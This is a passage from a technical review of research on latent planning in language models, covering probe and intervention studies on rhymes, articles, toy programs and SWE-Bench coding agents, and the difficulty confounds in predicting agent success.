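Most of the tests so far measure prediction, recall or question answering. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) also tested puzzles in which early moves depend on later ones. In Blocksworld, a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks to match a goal. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and a push that looks like progress can leave a box stuck in a corner. The other two puzzles were the 8-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a small grid, and Countdown.

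The networks that solved the puzzles never trained on source code, although the paper calls its training data "code curriculums". The code is a Python program, written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4, that generates meaningless sequences of symbols. The researchers train a small network only on these sequences, fine-tune a copy on solved puzzles, and measure how well the copy predicts correct answers. Claude then rewrites the program, and the new version replaces the old one only if the resulting copy does at least as well. Each search tries ten programs.

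To compare the results, Gu and colleagues trained new networks, with only 0.69 million parameters, for 60,000 steps on the output of each program. They then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on puzzles with solutions. The networks solved these shares of new puzzles:

| Warm-up | Blocksworld | 8-puzzle | Sokoban | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program from the search | 21.6% | 24.6% | 8.6% | 16.1% |
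| Claude's initial program | 5.3% | 15.6% | 1.3% | 15.6% |
| Program written by people | 1.9% | 17.2% | 1.9% | 13.6% |
| None | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 5.6% |

Meaningless sequences can therefore make a network better at learning tasks that require planning. The networks without a warm-up had 60,000 fewer training steps, so it is fairer to compare the programs with each other, and the best one from the search came first on every puzzle. But the Blocksworld average is unreliable because some networks solved none of the Blocksworld puzzles. Six of nine networks solved at least some with the best programs, compared with two of nine with the program written by people.

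The researchers then repeated the Blocksworld search without showing Claude any of the puzzles. None of the 298 rules it added concerned planning, but the resulting networks solved 19.6% of the puzzles, nearly as many as before. In the best programs, between 43% and 74% of the sequences still came from the general rules written by people, such as those for nesting, rearranging sequences and tracking a changing state. Programs developed for Blocksworld and Sokoban also worked about as well for English and Python as programs developed for those languages.

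Better state tracking could explain much of this. In the sample solutions that Gu and colleagues published, the less successful networks either made an illegal move or stopped before reaching the goal. A network makes an illegal move when it loses track of where the pieces are. One that keeps track will complete more puzzles even if it chooses each move by imitating the solutions in its training data, without representing later moves.

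An agent also needs to track a changing situation, so a model that learned to do this from code would probably be a better agent. But the hypothesis predicts a different benefit, that the model looks ahead. Solve rates alone can't show whether it does. Researchers would have to probe and intervene on its hidden states before the first move.

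## Tests for planning inside language models

Researchers have tested language models for internal planning, mostly with rhymes, grammar and short reasoning problems. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One 2026 study describes planning as universal in models with at least a billion parameters, while another found the kind of planning it tested for in only one of 14 models. The researchers meant different things by planning, so their measurements agree more than their conclusions do.

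### Reading later text from hidden states

Early tests relied on probes. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues tried to predict later tokens from a single hidden state. According to a summary in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), a simple probe could predict the model's likely output four tokens ahead, but only from some layers. Pal and colleagues did not call this planning.

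In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in three large models as the models continued random passages of ordinary text. The probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing the most common tokens.

The general subject of a text is easier to predict than its exact words. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a paragraph from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the break just before it. In one method, they copied the hidden states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map to translate the hidden states into a form that a separate model could turn into text. The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph. The model scored 0.20 with no context, 0.50 given the paragraph's first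 five tokens, and 0.82 given all the preceding text. A similar attempt to reconstruct the outline of a whole response from its starting point usually recovered little beyond the subject.

Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning a paragraph if someone can decode the paragraph's content before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this definition is too broad. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its output is predictable many tokens ahead, even though the model only has to add two each time.

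The same objection applies to a result in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), which had Llama and Qwen models generate random sequences. Hidden states contained much less information about distant tokens than about near ones, but later tokens became far more predictable as the sequence grew, and Qwen's hidden states eventually accounted for nearly all the variation in them. The paper interprets this partly as a sign that the model increasingly follows a plan. But a model that continued a pattern in its own earlier output would also become more predictable.

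A probe may also find information that the model does not use. An earlier study by Dong and colleagues had treated successful probing as evidence of planning. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama 3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four animals the model would choose, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 where 1 is perfect. They then replaced every hidden state at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model they tested switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The words before the animal were not specific to it either. In "a small, curious fox", for example, many other animals would fit equally well.

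### A definition with two conditions

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. A model plans a word if it has an internal representation of that word that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write the word, at least two tokens later.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make room for it.

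One test uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model might complete with "an accountant". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", and "an" is correct only because the next word starts with a vowel sound. The model has planned "accountant" if a representation of that word is already active at "is" and causes the model to write both "an" and "accountant".

By contrast, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. This meets only the first condition, because the model would write the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

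The article "an", like an import in a program, depends on something the model has not written yet. The second condition also separates latent planning from pre-caching, in which a computation does not have to help with the words in between.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. When the correct word was "an", the two smallest models still wrote "a" every time, the middle two sometimes wrote "an", and only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of cases.

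A second task used prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the answer is one. The 8B and 14B models always correctly chose "is". The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so their trouble was using the answer early enough to choose the verb.

To find out how the successful models did it, Hanna and Ameisen looked for sparse features at the end of the prompt that represented the coming word. When they switched off the "accountant" features, the models became less likely to write "an". When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models default to "a". The 4B and 8B models had such features too, and strengthening them also helped. Hanna and Ameisen say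 these models have the beginnings of a planning mechanism.

One simpler explanation of this result is that the "accountant" feature increases the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. But when Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while holding all the others fixed, the effect became much weaker. The feature therefore seems to work mainly through other features, which promote "a" or "an". Another simpler explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. This is less plausible for "is 1", where the models showed the same pattern.

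Results varied by language. In Spanish, where the article has to match the noun's gender, even the best model chose "la" in at most 60% of the cases that needed it. The researchers found few planning features for Spanish, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, the noun determines which measure word comes before it, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, although this test used only ten sentences.

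### Planning a rhyme

In all these tasks, the model has to look only a word or two ahead. Rhyming couplets can test planning further ahead, because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes and fits the sentence. In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed both the last word and the phrase leading up to it, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The team also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time.

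The team found features for a planned word in only about half the poems it examined. Either Claude does not always plan or the method missed some of the features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce them.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, but it mostly seemed to improvise, with little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features signalling that it was almost over directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, which contained the sound it had to match. This is retrieval, although it happens a few words before the rhyme.

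They then changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each new line and had the model finish it again, with the features still changed. If the earlier words in the new line had led to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more often than when it finished the original line. It found the rhyme equally often with both lines, so the intervention had changed the words in the middle of the line without making them lead to the new rhyme any better.

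In a few couplets, however, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active before a phrase like "in the night". Strengthening such features while the model continued simple stories sometimes led it to build a suitable phrase around the word. But even with the 14B model, only about 10% of cases produced coherent text that both prepared for the word and contained it.

### Why two studies of rhyme disagree

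Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", they averaged a model's hidden states over lines with each ending and took the difference between the two averages. They then enlarged this difference slightly and added it at a single position as the model read a new first line. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they added the difference towards "-ain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

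Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning. They removed the last word of the second line and had the model supply it without seeing the first line. In this example, many words could follow "enduring every", but "enduring sun and" leads naturally to "rain". In every model, the shortened lines led back to their original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written after an intervention led to the new rhyme about as often as the other lines led to their original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", though weaker in small models.

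Ma and Rui reached a much narrower conclusion after testing where 14 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, store the rhyme. In larger models, probes at the line break could often predict the rhyming word better than probes at later positions. They then replaced the hidden states at the line break with those from a line ending in a different word. The two words had similar meanings, such as "fright" and "fear", so the swap changed the sound far more than the subject.

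When the researchers replaced the hidden states in every layer at the line break, Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time. None of the other 13 models did so more than 7% of the time. Most of the others switched when the researchers replaced the hidden states at the last word of the first line instead. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, switched 75% of the time at the last word and 2% at the line break. Most models thus had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it.

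The three open-model studies of rhyme compare as follows:

| Study | Where it intervened | What it required | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The new rhyme, and earlier words that suit it better | The new rhyme in larger Qwen-3 models, but no better preparation |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word or line break | The new rhyme, and earlier words that lead to it | Both, to some degree, in all 23 models |
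| Ma and Rui | Last word or line break | The new rhyme after a change at the line break | Only in Gemma 3 27B |

The last two studies agree about the effect of changing the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B. In the other models, Maar and colleagues' interventions worked mainly at the last word of the first line.

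An effect at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its hidden state may be much like changing the word itself. A model that generated nearly all of the second line without planning its ending, and only then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line, would also switch rhymes.

The stronger evidence from Maar and colleagues is that the words of the second line led up to its rhyme even with the first line hidden. Ma and Rui's result does not contradict this, because a model could plan without storing anything useful at the line break. It could leave the information at the first line's last word and use it throughout the second line to choose its phrases. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, not whether the earlier words led up to it.

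However, the test with the hidden first line may exaggerate planning. Many words that rhyme with "night" are about light, including "bright" and "light". If the intervention passed on some of this meaning along with the sound, the model might write a line about moonlight that happened to lead to "night". Hanna and Ameisen changed features that represented sounds in short fragments of words, which probably carry less meaning, and found no better preparation. But they studied only Qwen-3 and left the first line visible, so the difference in results could also come from the models or the test.

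Among the open models, the evidence of planning a rhyme is strongest for Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui found that the information the model uses to rhyme moves from the last word of the line to the line break about halfway through its layers. Five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect at the line break. Maar and colleagues found that intervening at the line break also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, almost as much as intervening at the last word did.

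The studies also report different results for how small models choose between "a" and "an", but they used different tests. Maar and colleagues asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". In all 23 models, changing a hidden state at the end of the question to favor a different answer made the model use the article for that answer more often. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models below 2 billion parameters never wrote "an", but they tested whether a model chose the right article without intervention, which is much harder than showing some response to one. A small model could have a weak tendency to plan that rarely overcomes its preference for "a".

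### How far ahead models prepare

How far ahead models prepare depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial grammar or on path-finding puzzles. They compressed a model's hidden states from the prompt into one short code, and the hidden state that produced each later token into another. They then measured the mutual information between the prompt's code and each later token's code, to see how much information the computation on the prompt carried about each later choice.

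In the grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, but in the path-finding puzzles it did not decline steadily. On the shorter paths, the computation on the prompt contained more information about the second point after the start than about the first, as it would if the model were working backwards from the goal. It also contained information about correct paths that the model did not choose. This was about 7.6 times the information about a misleading path on the shorter puzzles, and about 1.5 times on the longer ones.

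Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference to these results. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the models' computation on the prompt was related to later choices, but they did not alter that computation to see whether the choices changed.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for plans in models that reason in writing before they answer. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained for the purpose by reinforcement learning. In one of their 12 tasks, a model counts how often a digit appears in a list and says whether the total is odd or even. Probes tried to read the answer from the hidden states as the model worked through the list:

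| Model | Three digits left | Two left | One left | All counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | not given | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Specially trained model | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

A random guess would score 0.5, so the probes could not detect the answer until the model had counted the last digit. The models could barely do this task without written reasoning. On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probes sometimes detected an early hint of the answer. But this hint was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to respond immediately, so it was probably a rough early guess and not the result of hidden reasoning.

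Knowing the answer is also different from having a plan. A person can decide to count the items in a list without knowing what the total will be. Xu and colleagues therefore tested for two signs of a plan that don't depend on the answer. The first was the length of the reasoning. Probes predicted it well for counting, where it can be inferred from the length of the list, but poorly for a task about finding connections in a graph, where the prompt gives no such clue. The second was the text of the next few steps. In the specially trained model, a probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, and accuracy generally declined after that. Probes could predict much further ahead only in highly regular tasks, such as counting.

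These negative results are limited to what the probes could detect. But they fit the view that a model that can write out intermediate steps does much of its planning in that text, where it can retrieve the plan at later steps.

### Size, task and training data

Larger models generally do better on these tests, but size alone is not enough. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice the size of Gemma 3 27B, yet it did not use the rhyme information at the line break. The open models are much smaller than today's strongest models, so the tests can't show how far ahead the strongest models plan.

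The planning mechanisms seem to be task-specific. Hanna and Ameisen found one for choosing "an" in a model that showed little backward planning in couplets. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect of their rhyme intervention to two attention heads, at least in the four couplets they examined closely. Heads of this kind contributed little when a model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model acquires planning abilities piecemeal, starting with those that are common in its training data and reduce its loss the most.

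If a model learns one mechanism for articles and another for rhymes, it might learn a third for imports that does nothing outside programming. That possibility weakens the case for the transfer link, the claim that planning learned from code helps agents with other work. Code could still teach something that several mechanisms share, such as keeping track of a changing state, but none of these tests measured that.

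None of these studies shows whether training on code causes planning, because none compares models that differ only in their training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues came closest by training separate models on grammar and on path-finding. But they tested each model on the kind of data it was trained on, so the difference between the models' results could come from either the training or the test.

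Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning suggest that training affects planning. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models generally planned rhymes better. Hanna and Ameisen found that tuning greatly improved the choice between "is" and "are" but slightly worsened the choice between "a" and "an". They attribute this difference to the data, since instruction tuning includes a lot of arithmetic, while the sentences about professions are more like ordinary pretraining text.

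Hanna and Ameisen also suspect, citing Bachmann and Nagarajan, that ordinary next-token training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model fails to predict it. In reinforcement learning, a bad early word can spoil the rest of the model's answer. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, an agent's ability to plan may come more from reinforcement learning than from the code in its pretraining data.

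These tests might reveal little if repeated on the six models that Aryabumi and colleagues trained with different shares of code, because those models have 470 million parameters, fewer than any model that has passed. Planning would be easier to find on programming problems, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* also examines, but finding it there would not by itself show that the model had learned from code to plan anything else.

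## What models hold internally about code they have not yet written

Programs are convenient for studying forward-looking computation because researchers can run them to see what they do at every step and whether they pass their tests. Researchers can then check how much of this they can predict from a model's hidden states before the model writes the code. The studies range from toy programs of a few instructions to agents that take dozens of steps to repair real software.

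### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random toy programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program had six to ten instructions, which told the robot to move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of grids, one from before the program ran and one from after, but never the grids in between. Given five new pairs, the trained model wrote a program that worked for all of them 92.4% of the time.

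Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the model's hidden states as it wrote. For the missing grids, the probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. Other probes predicted the same facts one or two instructions ahead, before the model had written those instructions.

Some instructions change none of these facts. Picking up a marker, for example, leaves the robot where it was. Jin and Rinard therefore compared the probes with a simple rule, which takes the robot's true current state and assumes that it will stay the same:

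| Method | Current state | One instruction later | Two instructions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer network as probe | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer network as probe | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Assume no change | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The rule did better than every probe one instruction ahead. Two instructions ahead, only the most powerful probe beat it, by 1.7 points.

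The comparison favours the rule, though, because the rule starts from the true state while a probe has to read the state from the model. Suppose the best probe had only carried forward its own reading of the current state, which was right 82.3% of the time. If its errors were unrelated to whether the state changed, it would have been right about 0.823 × 0.756, or 62%, of the time two instructions ahead. It scored 77.3%, so the hidden states probably contained information about instructions still to come. The model may have retrieved some of this information from the prompt, which shows the grid after the program has finished. Near the end of a program, the state two instructions later is already in the prompt.

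The hidden states might instead contain only a list of the instructions so far, with the probe learning what those instructions do. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions, recalculated the robot's states and trained new probes on the same hidden states. If the hidden states held only a list, the new probes should have been about as accurate as the originals. When they swapped left and right, the best probe's accuracy two instructions ahead fell only from 77.3% to 75.6%, but the gap had grown as the model learned to write correct programs. A more drastic change lowered accuracy to 65.6%. This fall is harder to interpret because the change also meant that every instruction could move or turn the robot, which makes its state harder to predict. The model seems to have represented what its programs do, and probably a little of what they would do next.

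### Suppressing a later token

Probes can't show whether a model uses this information. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues intervened on Gemma 2 2B while it solved MBPP programming problems. They say that the model is planning a later token if a sparse feature meets two criteria:

1. Future-token encoding: the feature favours the later token. To check this, the researchers convert the feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the later token must come near the top.
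2. Precursor influence: when they subtract the feature from the hidden state and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one other token on the way to the later one changes, and the later token disappears from the output.

These criteria resemble Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for latent planning, but the second criterion is looser. It requires only that the tokens in between change, not that they create a context where the later one fits.

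In one problem, the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the mark, which is the second value in each pair. It wrote this line:

```python
return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value. Without the part after the comma, Python would sort the list by subject name. So after writing `sorted(marks`, the model had to choose between a comma and a closing bracket, and the comma was right only if the model was about to tell Python to sort by the second value.

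When the model reached the word `sorted`, a feature that favoured `1` was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the resulting program failed its tests. The comma, like the "an" in "an accountant", is correct only because of what comes next. The model could retrieve the goal from the text, because the second value appeared in both the problem and the model's own description of the function. But it also seems to have anticipated how it would express that goal in Python.

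A second example is less convincing. The model had to write a function "to find the nth tetrahedral number", and its correct answer used the formula `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the `2` to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. That feature could not have been a plan for this formula, because the model had not yet read what it was supposed to find, although later features may have represented part of the formula. Suppressing the feature still led to a wrong program, which suggests that a feature can meet the criteria for a plan even if suppressing it only disrupts the model in general.

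Nainani and colleagues examined 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvising, meaning that a feature affects the later token only just before the model writes it. The other 36 got neither label. In some unclear cases, the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the model might have been retrieving it. In others, the intervention produced nonsense. The model sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next, and the researchers found no rule for when it did each. When they gave it the line about the carrot that Anthropic had used with Claude, it improvised the rhyme "habit".

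Nainani and colleagues also ran the original model, before instruction tuning, on the 24 classified problems. It solved all 11 improvising problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems, which may have been harder. Still, the original model often had plans, and bad plans caused some of its failures. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both `2` and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign produced the right one. They conclude that instruction tuning improves planning that already exists. If so, pretraining produced at least some of that planning, as the structure link requires, though Gemma's pretraining included much besides code.

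### Predicting whether a program will work

Other researchers have tried to predict a property of a whole program before the model starts writing it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with about four billion parameters. The model's first program passed the tests for 178 of them. Di Cicco trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether that first program would pass.

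Such a probe is usually measured by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problem that the model solved than to a randomly chosen problem that it failed, with ties counting as half. A probe that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

Di Cicco's probe had an AUC of 0.88 on problems it had not seen in training. Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.66. The probe still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states, so the hidden states contain much more than prompt length.

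That could just be a better estimate of difficulty. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and the main analysis used one attempt at each, so it can't distinguish a hard problem from an attempt that was going to fail. Models do represent difficulty before they start to answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes predicted how hard people find a problem with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64.

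Predicting failure also doesn't require a plan. A teacher can read an exam question and know that most of the class will get it wrong without working out an answer. Di Cicco's result shows lookahead, but it provides no evidence that the model has begun to design the program.

### Agents repairing software

In the most ambitious of these experiments, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus recorded 22,714 runs by agents based on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agents made up to ten attempts at each of 1,231 tasks from two collections of real software problems, SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. In each run, an agent read files, edited code and ran tests for at most 100 steps.

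After every edit, the researchers checked four properties of the program. Each result then remained the program's label until the next edit. They recorded the model's hidden states at every fifth token it wrote and trained linear probes to predict the current labels. These are the AUCs from the best layer, with SWE-Bench-Verified first and SWE-Bench-Pro second:

| Property | Meaning | Laguna-XS.2 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
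|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | The code parses or compiles | 0.57, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.74 |
| Full correctness | The program passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.81, 0.84 |
| Regression | A test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68, 0.75 | 0.72, 0.79 |

Well-formedness was hard to predict on SWE-Bench-Verified partly because over 92% of the programs were well formed, so the probes had few failures to learn from. The probes generally did best in the middle layers.

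The researchers then trained separate probes to predict the labels up to 50 steps later. For full correctness, the best layers of Laguna-XS.2 gave roughly these AUCs:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

To compare all distances fairly, the researchers left out the last 50 steps of every run from this analysis, and therefore every run shorter than 50 steps. This is why the figures at zero steps are higher than in the first table. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed the same pattern, with a steep fall over about the first 25 steps and then a plateau.

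Silva and colleagues call this reach of about 25 steps the agent's latent programming horizon. They argue that agents have an idea of the shape of their programs well before writing them. But none of the four properties describes a program's shape. For example, a probe for full correctness predicts whether a later version will pass its tests. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model represented which file the agent would edit, which function it would change or how it would fix the problem.

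Silva and colleagues also did not test whether the agents use the information. They acknowledge this, and suggest changing hidden states along a probe's direction to see whether the next edit changes.

### Labels that rarely change

The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, so a program's label often stayed the same for a long time. Imagine a 52-step run with edits at steps 20 and 40. If a probe at step 5 has to predict the label at step 10, nothing can happen to the program in between, and the correct answer is the current label. The table counts how often this happens if we start from every possible step in the run:

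| Steps ahead | Possible starting steps | No edit in between |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 37 (79%) |
| 10 | 42 | 22 (52%) |
| 25 | 27 | 0 |

A probe that could read only the program's current state would therefore do well a few steps ahead and steadily worse further out. Silva and colleagues' curves fall in much the same way. In this example, an edit always occurs within 25 steps, but the label may not change, because a failing program often still fails after an edit. In the actual data, 38% of runs had fewer than two edits.

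A probe can also gain accuracy just by recognizing whether the agent is still reading files or has begun to edit and test. The program starts with the fault that the agent is supposed to repair, so it fails the benchmark's tests and is labeled "incorrect" at every step until an edit fixes it. This matters particularly for the lookahead results, because no run exceeded 100 steps and the researchers left out the last 50 steps of each, so the probes saw at most the first half of any run.

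Silva and colleagues trained control probes on randomly shuffled labels. These had AUCs of about 0.5, so the original probes were not just fitting noise. No task appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes could not score well by memorizing tasks. Without retraining, probes for full and partial correctness had AUCs on the other benchmark only 0.04 to 0.09 lower than those of probes trained on it. When the researchers repeated the lookahead analysis up to 15 steps ahead with nearly all the runs, the curve had a similar shape.

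None of these controls accounts for labels that persist. The researchers could have compared each probe with a baseline that predicts the current label will stay the same, as Jin and Rinard did, or tested only cases in which an edit was about to change the label. The researchers also had no baseline that used only the step number.

### How far difficulty alone can go

Task difficulty can explain why the AUC stays above 0.5 even 50 steps ahead, but persistent labels can't easily do so. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the role of difficulty with two real tasks from the Django web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved one of them nine times and the other only once.

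Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in the runs and gives every run of the first task a score of 0.9 and every run of the second a score of 0.1. There are ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half.
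- In one pair, the success comes from the hard task and the failure from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them wrongly.

The AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but for two runs of the same task, the predictor can do no better than guess. With hundreds of tasks, same-task pairs barely affect the AUC. They make up only about 0.07% of the pairs in Laguna-XS.2's runs on SWE-Bench-Verified.

Keeping the training and test tasks separate does not solve this problem, because a probe can learn what hard tasks look like and recognize new ones. Difficulty is fairly easy to predict. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses features of the agent and the task to predict, before a run begins, whether a coding agent will solve the task. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, it reached an AUC of 0.84 on new tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, and 0.79 when it used only the problem statement. These figures are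 about as high as the best ones for predicting full correctness from the agents' hidden states, although they are for predicting the final result of a run, not the program's state during it.

Excluding short runs probably also left the lookahead experiment with a larger share of hard tasks than the full collections have, since all 19 coding agents in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) took more steps on harder tasks. The experiment would still have included tasks of varying difficulty.

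Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the role of difficulty using Silva and colleagues' SWE-Bench-Verified runs. They trained linear probes to predict whether a run would succeed from hidden states taken after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. To control for difficulty, they compared successful runs only with failed runs of the same task by the same model. The average AUC was close to chance, at 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one combination of layer and turn stood out for Qwen, at 0.551, and none did for Laguna.

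For Laguna, they also tried a predictor that used only the number of turns and the amount of text so far. When they compared runs from all tasks together, it beat the best hidden-state probe at each of the four points, by 0.03 to 0.09. Within a task, it was close to guessing, as the probes were.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) had earlier found the same thing in written mathematical reasoning. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. The probe's AUC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem.

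The new test of the programming horizon covered only the first ten turns and predicted only the final outcome, so the hidden states might still contain information about the next few edits. It also trained its probes on all the tasks together, which favours signs of task difficulty over fainter signs that separate two runs of the same task. The results for Laguna come from 142 tasks, enough to rule out an AUC of about 0.55 or higher but not a smaller effect.

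Runs seem to become more predictable later. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made predictions from the observable behaviour of older Llama 3 agents instead of their hidden states, and the AUC within a task rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. For the two newer models, it reached 0.66 only when the predictions used the whole run. By then the agent has written most of its code and seen its test results, so a correct prediction requires much less lookahead.

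A better test of planning would compare runs in which an agent fixes the same fault in different ways. Before the first edit, researchers would use a probe to predict which fix the agent will choose. They would then replace the relevant part of the hidden state with the same part from a run that used a different fix, and see whether the agent switched. Difficulty could not explain a positive result, because the task would be the same in every run. But agents often describe a fix before making it, and those notes could explain the result, so the researchers would have to intervene before the agent had written anything about the fix.

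### Comparing models with and without extra code

To find out whether training on code produces planning, researchers could run these tests on pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama, or Gemma and CodeGemma, but a search found no study that had applied a planning test to such a pair. Kim and colleagues compared several pairs on entity tracking, but they examined only the models' answers, not their hidden states.

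The closest comparison is *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which examined how Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder compute the result of a short program, such as one that updates two variables four times in a loop. The prompt contains the whole program and stops just before the result, which is always a single digit.

Chen and colleagues trained probes to find the first layer from which the answer can be read. They then copied the hidden state from each layer into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. In the 7-billion-parameter Coder model, this typically produced the answer only when the hidden state came from about 11 layers after the point where a probe could first read it, a gap of more than a third of the model's depth. This again shows that a hidden state can contain information in a form the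 model cannot yet use.

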